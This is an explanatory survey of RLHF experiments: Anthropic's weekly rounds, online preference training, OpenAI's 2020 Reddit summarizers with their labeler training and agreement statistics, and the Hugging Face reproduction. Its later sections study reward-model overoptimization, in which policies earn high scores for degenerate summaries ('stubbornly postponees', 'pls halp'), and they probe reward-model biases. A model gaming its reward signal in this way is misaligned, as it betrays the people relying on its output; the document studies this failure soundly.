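### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues tested whether it is worth collecting human judgments of newer policies' replies. They were training a general 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked with it and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. The researchers had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They suspected that these models had been trained on too few good replies, and that better policies would supply more.

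The data on helpfulness came in three parts. The first had 44,000 comparisons of replies from an early model not yet trained with RLHF. The second had 52,000, collected with a model that usually wrote 16 replies and kept those a reward model scored highest. The third had 22,000 comparisons of replies from RLHF policies, which the team replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three parts to one trained without the third, but the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, the researchers trained two new policies with the same settings and the same total number of comparisons. One learned from the first part alone, and the other from about 15,000 comparisons from each part. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the newer data.

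This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, but it has two limits. Only a third of the mixed data came from the weekly policies, so the result does not separate their contribution from that of the second part, in which a reward model had picked the best replies. Bai and colleagues also say that their crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, so newer comparisons may have been better partly because better workers made them. Using datasets of equal size does not correct for that.

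The weekly rounds narrowed the range of replies being compared, because RLHF makes a policy's output less varied. The team countered this by deploying several versions of the policy at once. The crowdworkers' choices also became harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with them on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first part, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

### Fresh samples without new human labels

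Researchers have separately studied whether the policy needs to generate new text during training. The question became practical with methods such as DPO, which can train on a fixed set of comparisons without any sampling. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on four datasets, including OpenAI's summarization comparisons.

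The offline policy learned directly from the recorded pairs. For the online policy, a model trained on the same pairs to predict preferences evaluated new samples from the policy throughout training. Both policies used the same loss function. A separate preference model took the place of human evaluators.

The policies that trained on their own samples generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and they reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summarization and for a set of comparisons about helpfulness. Both approaches used the same preference data, so new information from people cannot explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations, including the variety and quality of the fixed samples, but none accounted for it convincingly. Offline training improved when the fixed samples resembled the starting policy's output.

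In these terms, even the 2019 runs in which people labeled only the original model's samples were online, because PPO trained on the policy's new samples and a reward model scored them. The result therefore supports online training, which all three of OpenAI's arrangements used, but it gives no direct evidence on whether people should also judge the newer samples.

When a model labels the comparisons, new ones are easy enough to produce that researchers can discard the old ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes an online setup that generates new comparisons from the current policy after a fixed number of training steps and discards the previous set. In 2019 it made sense to keep the old labels, and OpenAI trained each new reward model on every human label collected up to that point.

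### Live updating with a simulated labeler

The closest recent counterpart to the 2019 experiment is *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model under versions of all three arrangements. The live version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. The batched version started new models from scratch after every 25,600 choices. The third version used only samples from the starting model.

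They also tried a fourth version, which selected pairs for labeling more carefully. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model then predicted which response in each pair would win, and the system selected the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative, but a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." reveals almost nothing. This version applied active learning, which Ziegler and colleagues had suggested for batches, to live training.

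With fewer than 20,000 choices, the fourth version matched what original-model-only training achieved with 200,000. This advantage comes from both live updating and the better choice of questions, so it does not measure the value of live updating alone. It is also weak evidence about batches, because at 20,000 choices the batched version was still collecting its first set and had not yet differed from original-model-only training. Asghari and colleagues expect, by extrapolation, a thousandfold advantage with a million choices.

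They agree that shorter intervals between batches bring larger gains, and they present the computation needed to retrain from scratch each time as the main obstacle. Live updating avoids this retraining but can be unstable. In their tests, earlier live algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, so some of the difficulty of live training does not come from the people involved.

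In the experiment, a larger model trained on real human feedback supplied all the choices and judged the results, in place of people. It answered immediately, applied the same standard throughout and needed no benchmark questions, so the experiment left out the problem that had troubled OpenAI most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of repeated rounds of training, also uses a large reward model in place of human labelers.

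The later evidence therefore supports training on fresh samples far more strongly than it supports live labeling, and none of these studies shows that people need to label while a policy trains. Policies do better when they train on their own current text. New human judgments of that text probably help too, although the main test with human labelers used weekly rounds and a changing group of workers. The DeepMind results suggest that continuous judgments could greatly reduce the number of labels needed if people could give them as quickly and consistently as a model does.

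### Current practice

*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) points out that asking people about every response is usually too expensive, so developers collect a fixed dataset instead. It mentions ChatGPT as a possible exception, since OpenAI could collect feedback from its users continuously. Such feedback has its own problems, as the 2025 update to GPT-4o showed.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as evidence that repeated rounds with new data improve a model considerably. It suggests that new samples cover more of the possible responses and keep the reward model from scoring unfamiliar text, which was also the argument for live labeling in 2019. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a similar compromise for training without a reward model. Because constant access to a judge raises computing and annotation costs, researchers generate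 a batch of samples from a recent policy before training starts or resumes, and can mix it with older data.

When human labeling happens now depends partly on the companies that sell it. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the labeling company refine the task in the first weeks, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Llama 2's developers went through 14 such stages. Labeling companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a buyer cannot simply postpone a delivery when its model isn't ready. A team that falls behind may have to keep paying for comparisons of samples from a model it no longer trusts.

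According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers usually run the pipeline more than once in production, and they keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. Policy training runs on a much faster cycle. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that draw new samples from the policy at every gradient step. A reward model scores the samples or, in mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers, so training doesn't have to wait for a person.

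## The 2020 summarizers: batches of labels, trained labelers and results

In 2020, OpenAI collected labels in batches, as it had planned, and returned to summarization, the task that had gone worst the year before. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers for Reddit posts on 64,832 comparisons. The largest 2019 summarizers had used nearly as many labels, so the data differed mainly in how people produced it.

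The researchers wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. A good labeler was therefore one who made the same choices the researchers would have made, and the researchers could measure how often that happened.

### Training the labelers

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the paper, puts the final number at about 80 contractors. They came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

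New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some answers, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough and worked fast enough. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one possible motive for the shortcut suspected in 2019, although speed still affected who was kept.

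The instructions named six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and matching the post's style. If the post was a request for advice, for example, a good summary would be one too. There was no formula for weighing the qualities against each other, and labelers had to learn how to do it through practice and feedback.

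Labelers read the summaries and wrote down their interpretations before seeing the post. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story can miss. It probably also made the 2019 shortcut less useful, because labelers had to read each summary to restate it, whether or not it copied the post.

Labelers then rated the pair on a 9-point scale, from certain that one summary was better to certain that the other was. OpenAI trained the reward model only on which summary they preferred, not on how strongly they preferred it.

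Throughout the project, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. The researchers occasionally answered labeling questions themselves. Labelers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room, during office hours or in one-on-one video calls. OpenAI dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

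The researchers also worried that labelers' standards might shift over the months. As a control, they included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Each side's share of wins stayed roughly constant.

Even with this preparation, some comparisons had no clear answer. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. She feared she would cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and she was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both problems but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but covered only the fear of crying. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

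### Four generations of reward models

Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose "what seemed best at the time" instead of following the orderly cycle of batches that OpenAI had proposed in 2019. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far.

Many of the samples came from best-of-N, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. A program draws N summaries from a supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so the policy needs no further training.

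| Generation | Reward model parameters | Comparisons | New sources of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 10,790 | Reddit posters; a supervised model with 750 million parameters |
| 2 | 6.7 billion | 41,914 | Supervised models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters; best of 8 |
| 3 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 47,145 | A newer supervised model; best of 8 and best of 63; the first reinforcement learning policy |
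| 4 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,709 | The final supervised models; best-of-N with N up to 512; three more reinforcement learning policies |

The counts are sums of the individual pairings the paper lists. The last count is 123 short of the paper's stated total of 64,832 comparisons, and the paper does not explain the difference.

About 63% of the comparisons in the final dataset involved only human-written summaries and ordinary samples from supervised models. Another 23% included a summary from a reinforcement learning policy. Most of these were collected in the last round, when nearly half of the 17,564 new comparisons were between two summaries from the same reinforcement learning policy.

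Those late labels covered policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the supervised model. The final policies ended at 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. The last reward model was therefore trained on summaries from policies about as far from the supervised model as those it later scored, although two policies at the same distance can still write quite different text. Live labeling was meant to provide this coverage, and here OpenAI got it while keeping the reward model fixed during each run.

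### Agreement in 2019 and 2020

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time in 2020 on summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, compared with 38% in 2019 on Reddit summaries. The two rates are not directly comparable because people chose among four summaries in 2019, when random answers would have agreed 25% of the time, and between two in 2020, when random answers would have agreed 50% of the time.

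A simple correction assumes that two people reach the same considered answer on a share $k$ of the questions and choose at random on the rest. With $n$ options, they would then agree at a rate of $a = k + (1-k)/n$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

For 2019 this is $(0.38 - 0.25)/0.75$, or 17%, and for 2020 it is $(0.77 - 0.50)/0.50$, or 54%.

| Who made the two choices | 2019, raw | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw | 2020, corrected |
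|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Two labelers | 46% | 28% | 69% | 37% |

Agreement between researchers hardly changed, which suggests that judging summaries was about as hard in both years. Agreement between researchers and labelers tripled. The standard errors on the corrected figures are about 7 points for 2019 and 4 for 2020, so chance cannot explain the rise.

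The 2019 figures here come from an appendix table in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The main text gives 46% as the rate for researchers and labelers, which would be 28% after correction. Even from 28%, the corrected rate would have nearly doubled by 2020.

Some of the increase comes from how the researchers counted, because in 2020 they left out comparisons on which either person had no preference, whereas in 2019 everyone had to choose. The samples also came from different models. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a rise from 17% to 54%.

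The 2019 labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as people would if they shared a rule of their own. The 2020 labelers agreed with the researchers more than with each other, which fits people trying to apply the researchers' standard and sometimes making mistakes.

The 77% figure is for only one kind of comparison. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time over the whole training set. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest ones. The hardest comparisons were between two samples from the same reinforcement learning policy. Researchers also agreed with each other on these only about 65% of the time, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed them.

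Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison, preferring to spend the time on more comparisons.

The labelers' confidence ratings were meaningful. The rating scale had certainty at both ends and indifference in the middle. In its 2024 reproduction of the project, Hugging Face sorted comparisons by rating and checked how often its largest reward model predicted the labeler's choice. The reproduction treats ratings near 1 as low confidence and finds the high accuracy there odd, but these ratings indicate certainty, which explains the accuracy.

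| Distance from the middle of the scale | Accuracy, ratings below 5 | Accuracy, ratings above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (ratings 1 and 9) | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| 3 (ratings 2 and 8) | 71.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 (ratings 3 and 7) | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| 1 (ratings 4 and 6) | 58.9% | 58.1% |

Labelers' choices were most predictable when they felt confident, but including their less confident labels still improved OpenAI's reward models.

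### Results on Reddit posts

In the main evaluation, labelers compared each model's summaries with those that the Reddit posters had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's about 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model with 13 billion parameters (12 billion according to OpenAI's post) 43% of the time.

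The new win rates are lower than in 2019, when the main Reddit summarizer beat the human-written summaries 96% of the time. But win rates depend on the quality of the labelers' judgments, and the 2019 labelers gave lead-3, the copying baseline, an even higher score. In the 2020 evaluation, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

OpenAI reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed, which complicates the result. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeler's choice from the systems that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to 0 gives the expected result for summaries of equal length.

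Correcting for length lowered the larger policy's win rate from 70% to 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. Most of the improvement remains, but anyone who quotes the 70% should mention that part of it comes from using more of the allowed length.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points, and overall quality. The policies did better than the supervised models on all four, most clearly on coverage. Labelers gave the larger policy's summaries a perfect overall rating 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

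One post came from a woman with two jobs who had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, and so had no shifts that week. The larger supervised model incorrectly wrote that she had been "scheduled for the wrong week", and its summary received a 3 overall. The summary from the policy of the same size got the facts right, included the question of how she could redeem herself, and received a 5. The poster's own summary received a 6. A baseline summary copied the first two sentences of the post, which were about her age, her boss's age and the two jobs. It was completely accurate but received only a 3, whereas a copy like that might well have won in 2019.

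The human-written summaries are a modest standard. Posters wrote them quickly for other Reddit users, and OpenAI acknowledges that people could write better ones. A policy that beats them may not summarize better than a careful person would.

### News articles and copying

The researchers then had the Reddit-trained models summarize CNN/Daily Mail news articles without further training. The average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were as follows.

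| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy scored almost as well as the model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. It also received at most 512 tokens of each article, while the news model received up to 1,999. The supervised Reddit model scored much lower, so human feedback had clearly taught the policy something about summaries that was not specific to Reddit.

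Training on news summaries also had a drawback. For an article about a Dutch company that had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London, the human-written summary described how an artist had built the robots but left out the event. The model trained on such summaries also left out the event and received a 4. The Reddit-trained policy described the event and received a 5.

OpenAI says that the policy's summaries would be rated above the human-written news summaries at equal length, but the published averages do not settle this. The researchers estimated that each additional 100 characters raised ratings by 0.87 for the policy and 0.14 for the human-written summaries. At those rates, lengthening the policy's summaries to 314 characters would raise their rating to 6.46, well above that of the human-written ones. Shortening the human-written summaries to 175 characters would lower their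 rating to 5.35, still slightly above the policy's 5.25. The second estimate is probably safer, because the first assumes that the policy's trend continues far beyond the lengths it normally wrote.

Copying, the main defect of the 2019 summarizers, did not return. Stiennon and colleagues measured it as the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the source in the same order. A summary can score high by borrowing many short phrases, so the scores are not comparable with the 2019 counts of whole copied sentences.

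| Word pairs shared with the source | Reddit, 1.3 billion | Reddit, 6.7 billion | News, 1.3 billion | News, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on Reddit | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Training on human choices made the larger model copy slightly less than the supervised model of the same size, and the smaller model copy slightly more. This may be because copying helps more when a model paraphrases less reliably, but the researchers did not test this.

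### What caused the improvement

The 2020 project succeeded where the earlier one had failed, but almost everything had changed.

| | Main summarizers, 2019 | Main summarizers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point | Pretrained model | Supervised model |
| Reddit data | Original TL;DR dataset | Filtered for quality and length |
| Labelers | Freelancers managed by Scale | Contractors trained by OpenAI |
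| Labeling | Live | Batched |
| One comparison | Best of four | Better of two |

In the 2020 project, the supervised model and the policy of the same size had the same pretraining, and the policy started from a supervised model, so the gap between them measures what the comparisons and reinforcement learning together contributed. The supervised models were at a slight disadvantage because the researchers had trained them at lower numerical precision and forgot to correct for it. They estimate that the effect was smaller than that of a 20% difference in model size, which is far too small to matter here.

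That comparison does not show why human feedback worked better in 2020 than in 2019. Finding the reason requires comparing runs that differ in fewer ways.

The starting point probably explains much of the drop in copying. The 2019 summarizer that started from a supervised model had also copied little, but most of its Reddit summaries were inaccurate, so that starting point alone did not ensure accuracy.

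The larger policy beat the smaller one, and larger reward models predicted labelers' choices more accurately. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

Growing from the 2019 model's size to 6.7 billion parameters takes about three doublings, which would add between 5 and 6 points of accuracy. A team would need more than 30 times as many labels to gain as much from labels alone. This extrapolation is rough, since the experiment covered only 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, but it suggests that using a larger model was a cheaper way to make the reward more accurate than collecting more labels.

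However, accuracy here means predicting what labelers choose, so a larger reward model trained on the 2019 labels would have learned the preference for copied sentences even more precisely. Size alone could not have fixed the 2019 result, and better labels must have contributed. But better labels alone might not have been enough for GPT-2, because it made so many mistakes whenever it used its own words.

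The effect of the labelers' training is harder to isolate. When Stiennon and colleagues removed data from the labelers with lower agreement rates, the reward model did not improve. This does not necessarily mean that label quality is unimportant, because these labelers had all passed the same training. Their mistakes were probably mostly random, and so did less harm than the habit many labelers shared in 2019.

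Filtering the posts probably made the 2020 evaluation harder for the policy, because its summaries were compared with better human-written ones. The reward model scored the discarded human-written summaries lower on average than those the researchers kept. The filter may also have improved the supervised models, which were trained on the remaining summaries.

No run used the new labelers with live labeling or the old labelers with batches, so the experiments don't separate the effect of batching from the effect of changing labelers. The main benefit of batching may have been that it gave the researchers time to check labels.

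The reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, noticed some of these gaps. According to the reviews in NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asked whether anyone had tested the claim that batched labeling was better than live labeling, and another wanted a direct comparison with the 2019 system, the closest earlier work. This comparison would have been informative because the new labelers could have judged both systems' summaries side by side.

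The same reviewer wrote that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". It may not have been a novel research contribution, but it was probably among the changes that mattered most. The reviewers generally agreed that the method itself was not new, two of them at length, but the results won them over. After OpenAI's reply, one reviewer raised their score from 6 to 7, and the one who had asked for the comparison raised theirs from 2 to 6.

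### The missing demonstrations

The most important missing comparison is with a supervised model trained on excellent summaries that the same people were paid to write for the same number of hours. The supervised models OpenAI tested imitated summaries that Reddit posters had written for free, while the policies learned from thousands of hours of paid labeling. Stiennon and colleagues agree that the missing comparison would have been the fair one, and say they left it out because it was too expensive.

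The experiment shows that training on comparisons works better than imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but it doesn't show whether it works better than imitating summaries that cost as much to collect as the comparisons. The researchers expect comparisons to be more useful on tasks where writing a good example takes great skill or a long time, since judging can then be much easier than writing. This advantage is smaller for two-sentence summaries.

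Reinforcement learning for the larger policy also took a lot of computing power, about 320 GPU-days, or nearly 11 months on a single graphics processor. One NeurIPS reviewer remarked that this put the system out of reach for many researchers, especially as the team had presumably trained such models many times during development. OpenAI answers that a small policy trained on human feedback can beat a much larger supervised model, so for a single specific task the method may be cheaper than scaling up.

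### Whether reinforcement learning was necessary

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, argued that OpenAI had combined two nearly unrelated ideas: learning what people prefer from their choices, and using reinforcement learning to train a model on a score for the whole text. The paper made it hard to tell how much each had contributed, and reinforcement learning is costly and often unstable.

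The post proposed a simpler method, in which labelers would mark specific mistakes and training would directly lower the probability of the marked tokens. For example, if a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a labeler could mark the one wrong word. Under OpenAI's method, the labeler rejects the whole text, the reward model has to infer the reason, and reinforcement learning then has to find the word again.

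A commenter replied that this would still require a way to turn people's annotations into training signals, and that it resembled OpenAI's method with a horizon of one token. nostalgebraist agreed that some versions would, with rewards taken from the annotations and a KL penalty added, but stressed that OpenAI's policy received its reward only at the end.

The proposal suits factual errors well, but not the 2020 results as much, because the policies improved most in coverage. A labeler has no token to mark when a summary omits a fact, or when it is accurate throughout but misses the purpose of the post.

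The objection has more support where it concerns the compute that reinforcement learning requires. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries similar in quality. The reward model therefore seems to have been the essential part, with PPO one way of using it. Best-of-N avoids the compute of PPO training but needs more for each request, because it has to write and score N summaries to return one.

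The post also objected that the final judges were the same labelers whose choices had trained the policy. It argued that the supervised models predictably did worse because they had never learned from these people: "if you train on what they like, they like the result more". The labelers' high agreement with researchers partly answers this objection, because it shows that others shared their taste. But the researchers had trained the labelers to share their standard, and no outside group judged the summaries.

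Commenters also discussed why the results had improved since 2019. One pointed out that the KL penalty could not be the reason, since the 2019 project already used it. Another agreed, and guessed that better labels and larger models were the main causes. Gwern Branwen, who had failed to improve generated music with the 2019 code, gave more weight to model size. He doubted that poor labels were his problem, because he had rated the tunes himself. He thought that his small reward model had needed more examples than he could give it to learn his taste.

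### A reproduction with open models

The Hugging Face reproduction tests the role of size more directly, by training openly available Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same labels, which OpenAI had released. The training file contains 92,858 comparisons, more than the total given in the paper. The team repeated each run with four random seeds, which shows how much results vary by chance. OpenAI could not afford to measure this with human labelers in 2019.

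| Pythia reward model | Accuracy on Reddit comparisons | Accuracy on news comparisons | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 62.8% | 62.7% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

The first two columns of results show how often the reward models predicted labelers' choices. The test was demanding because the Reddit validation set pairs summaries from 241 combinations of policies, compared with 47 in the training set. Accuracy on news was almost the same as on Reddit, even though the reward models had not trained on any news comparisons.

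For the last column, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, judged the same pairs. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, even though it predicted the labelers' choices fairly well. This suggests that it relied on features that happened to correlate with those choices, while the larger models had learned a more general idea of quality.

GPT-3.5 also judged the finished policies. It preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy to the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger Pythia sizes did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. The 80% figure can't be compared directly with the 70% for OpenAI's larger policy, because the judges were different. The results partly answer nostalgebraist's objection, since GPT-3.5 had not supplied the training labels but also favored the policies.

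Length again affected the results, as the policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models and their win rate rose with length. When the team compared summaries of similar relative length, the policies still won more often at every length. An optional step that rescales the rewards before each update led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but the policies with and without it did about equally well at equal lengths.

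The team also compared the fine-tuned models' token choices with the pretrained model's. Most of the tokens the fine-tuned models chose were ones the pretrained model already ranked first, and the differences were concentrated at the beginning and end of the summary. The ability to summarize seems to come largely from pretraining, which may be part of the reason a larger model gained so much from the same labels.

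DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, is close to what nostalgebraist had wished for. Hugging Face trained DPO models on the same data and used their probabilities to predict labelers' choices. The DPO models were less accurate than ordinary reward models at all three sizes and with all four seeds. The test measured only prediction, so it does not show which method produces better summaries.

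Two of the four policies with 1 billion parameters failed. They moved about 50 and 85 nats away from the supervised model and received higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, but their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5 chose these summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

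## The 2020 test of how far a reward model can be optimized

The two failed Pythia policies earned high rewards for unreadable summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had deliberately produced this kind of failure to find out how far a policy can raise a reward model's score before people start to like its summaries less. Optimizing past that point is called overoptimization.

The researchers took a reward model from the third of the project's four generations and trained policies against it with PPO, using a range of KL coefficients. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit posters had written. The researchers plotted the reward model's predictions next to the labelers' choices.

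With a strong penalty, the policies improved on the supervised model. As the penalty weakened, the labelers' preference for the summaries fell behind the reward model's prediction, then dropped while the prediction kept rising. Eventually the two became anti-correlated.

Policies trained against this reward model ended much further from the supervised model when the coefficient was smaller. The distance was 3.8 nats with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07 and 19 nats with 0.05. The sweep reached about 250 nats.

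The project's final policies also used a coefficient of 0.05, but with newer reward models. Stiennon and colleagues report no such sweep for those reward models, so it is unclear how close the final policies came to the peak.

### Summaries at 250 nats

A summary had at most about 48 tokens, so 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token. At that distance, a typical token is about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the supervised model. For the larger final policy, at 14 nats, the factor is about 1.3.

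For a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimized policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". For another user's post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". In most of the published samples, somebody stubbornly does or postpones something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", and this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life "thoght wise?". These summaries end with a demand for change and often "pls halp".

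Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post. The 2019 output, by contrast, was gibberish. The 2019 classifier scored a text only on whether it was positive, but the 2020 reward model also took the post as input, so a summary had to match the post to score well.

The stock phrases may also come from the posts, many of which asked for advice about relationships. A good summary of such a post often mentions the problem, what the writer has tried, the consequences and the request for help. The stock phrases supply all of these, whether or not they fit the post. One summary described a person who had lost their job almost a year earlier and was looking for motivation as a "kid" who "stubbornly postponees pursuing job". This explanation is a guess, since nobody reports testing which phrases raised the reward.

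### Searching for the reward model's errors

A reward model has limited capacity and learns from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Of the 47,145 comparisons used to train the reward model in this experiment, only 2,599, or about 6%, included a summary from a reinforcement learning policy. That policy was 1.8 nats from its supervised model. The most heavily optimized summaries in the data were the best of 63 samples, at 3.2 nats, so the reward model was extrapolating almost entirely when it scored a policy at 250 nats. For example, the earlier models were unlikely to end a summary with "pls halp", so no labeler had rejected a summary that did.

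At first, PPO can raise the score most easily by improving the summaries. Once the policy has made most of the improvements that the reward model can detect, it can gain more by producing text that the reward model overrates. The more thoroughly PPO searches, the more of this text it finds. New labels could have corrected these scores, unlike the scores that copied sentences received in 2019.

### Probes of the final reward models

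Stiennon and colleagues also checked the final reward models for errors directly. They built pairs of summaries in which one was clearly meant to be better, and counted how often the models chose it.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
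| First three sentences | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | The same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | The same with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The reward models were very good at detecting who had done what to whom. But the larger model barely preferred a title to the same title repeated twice, and did much worse on this test than the smaller one.

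The last test used only posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice. About two thirds of the time, the smaller reward model gave the summary with the pointless question a higher score. It had probably learned from the many advice posts that a good summary ends with a question. A policy that added a question to every summary would have raised its score on these posts while making its summaries worse.

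Another test measured a bias toward length. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers, who did not know which version was the edited one, compared the two. When the edit made the summary longer, labelers preferred it 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model 89.2%. When the edit made it shorter, labelers preferred it 76.2% of the time and the reward model only 66.0%. (The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shorter edits, 76.4% and 62.6%.)

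The researchers also tested the reward models on pairs of summaries from a single model. The table shows how often each method of judging agreed with a labeler.

| Judge | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
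| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The reward models were less accurate on the policy's summaries, but labelers also agreed less with each other on these, probably because the summaries were more alike. The larger reward model still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did, so it remained useful at 14 nats. The smaller reward model was biased toward length here too. It scored the longer of two policy summaries higher 62.0% of the time, while labelers chose the longer one 55.8% of the time.

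### Best-of-N and ROUGE

ROUGE predicted which of the policy's summaries people would prefer no better than chance. To test the effect of optimizing ROUGE, Stiennon and colleagues generated N summaries and kept the one that scored highest, using either ROUGE or a reward model to score them. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores, so the comparison is fair even though ROUGE and the reward model use different scales.

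Best-of-N also has a KL divergence that can be calculated without any sampling. For a given summary, let $u$ be the share of the supervised model's samples that score lower. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of N multiplies a summary's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen summaries:

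$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of N samples. The formula assumes that ties are rare.

| N | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 |

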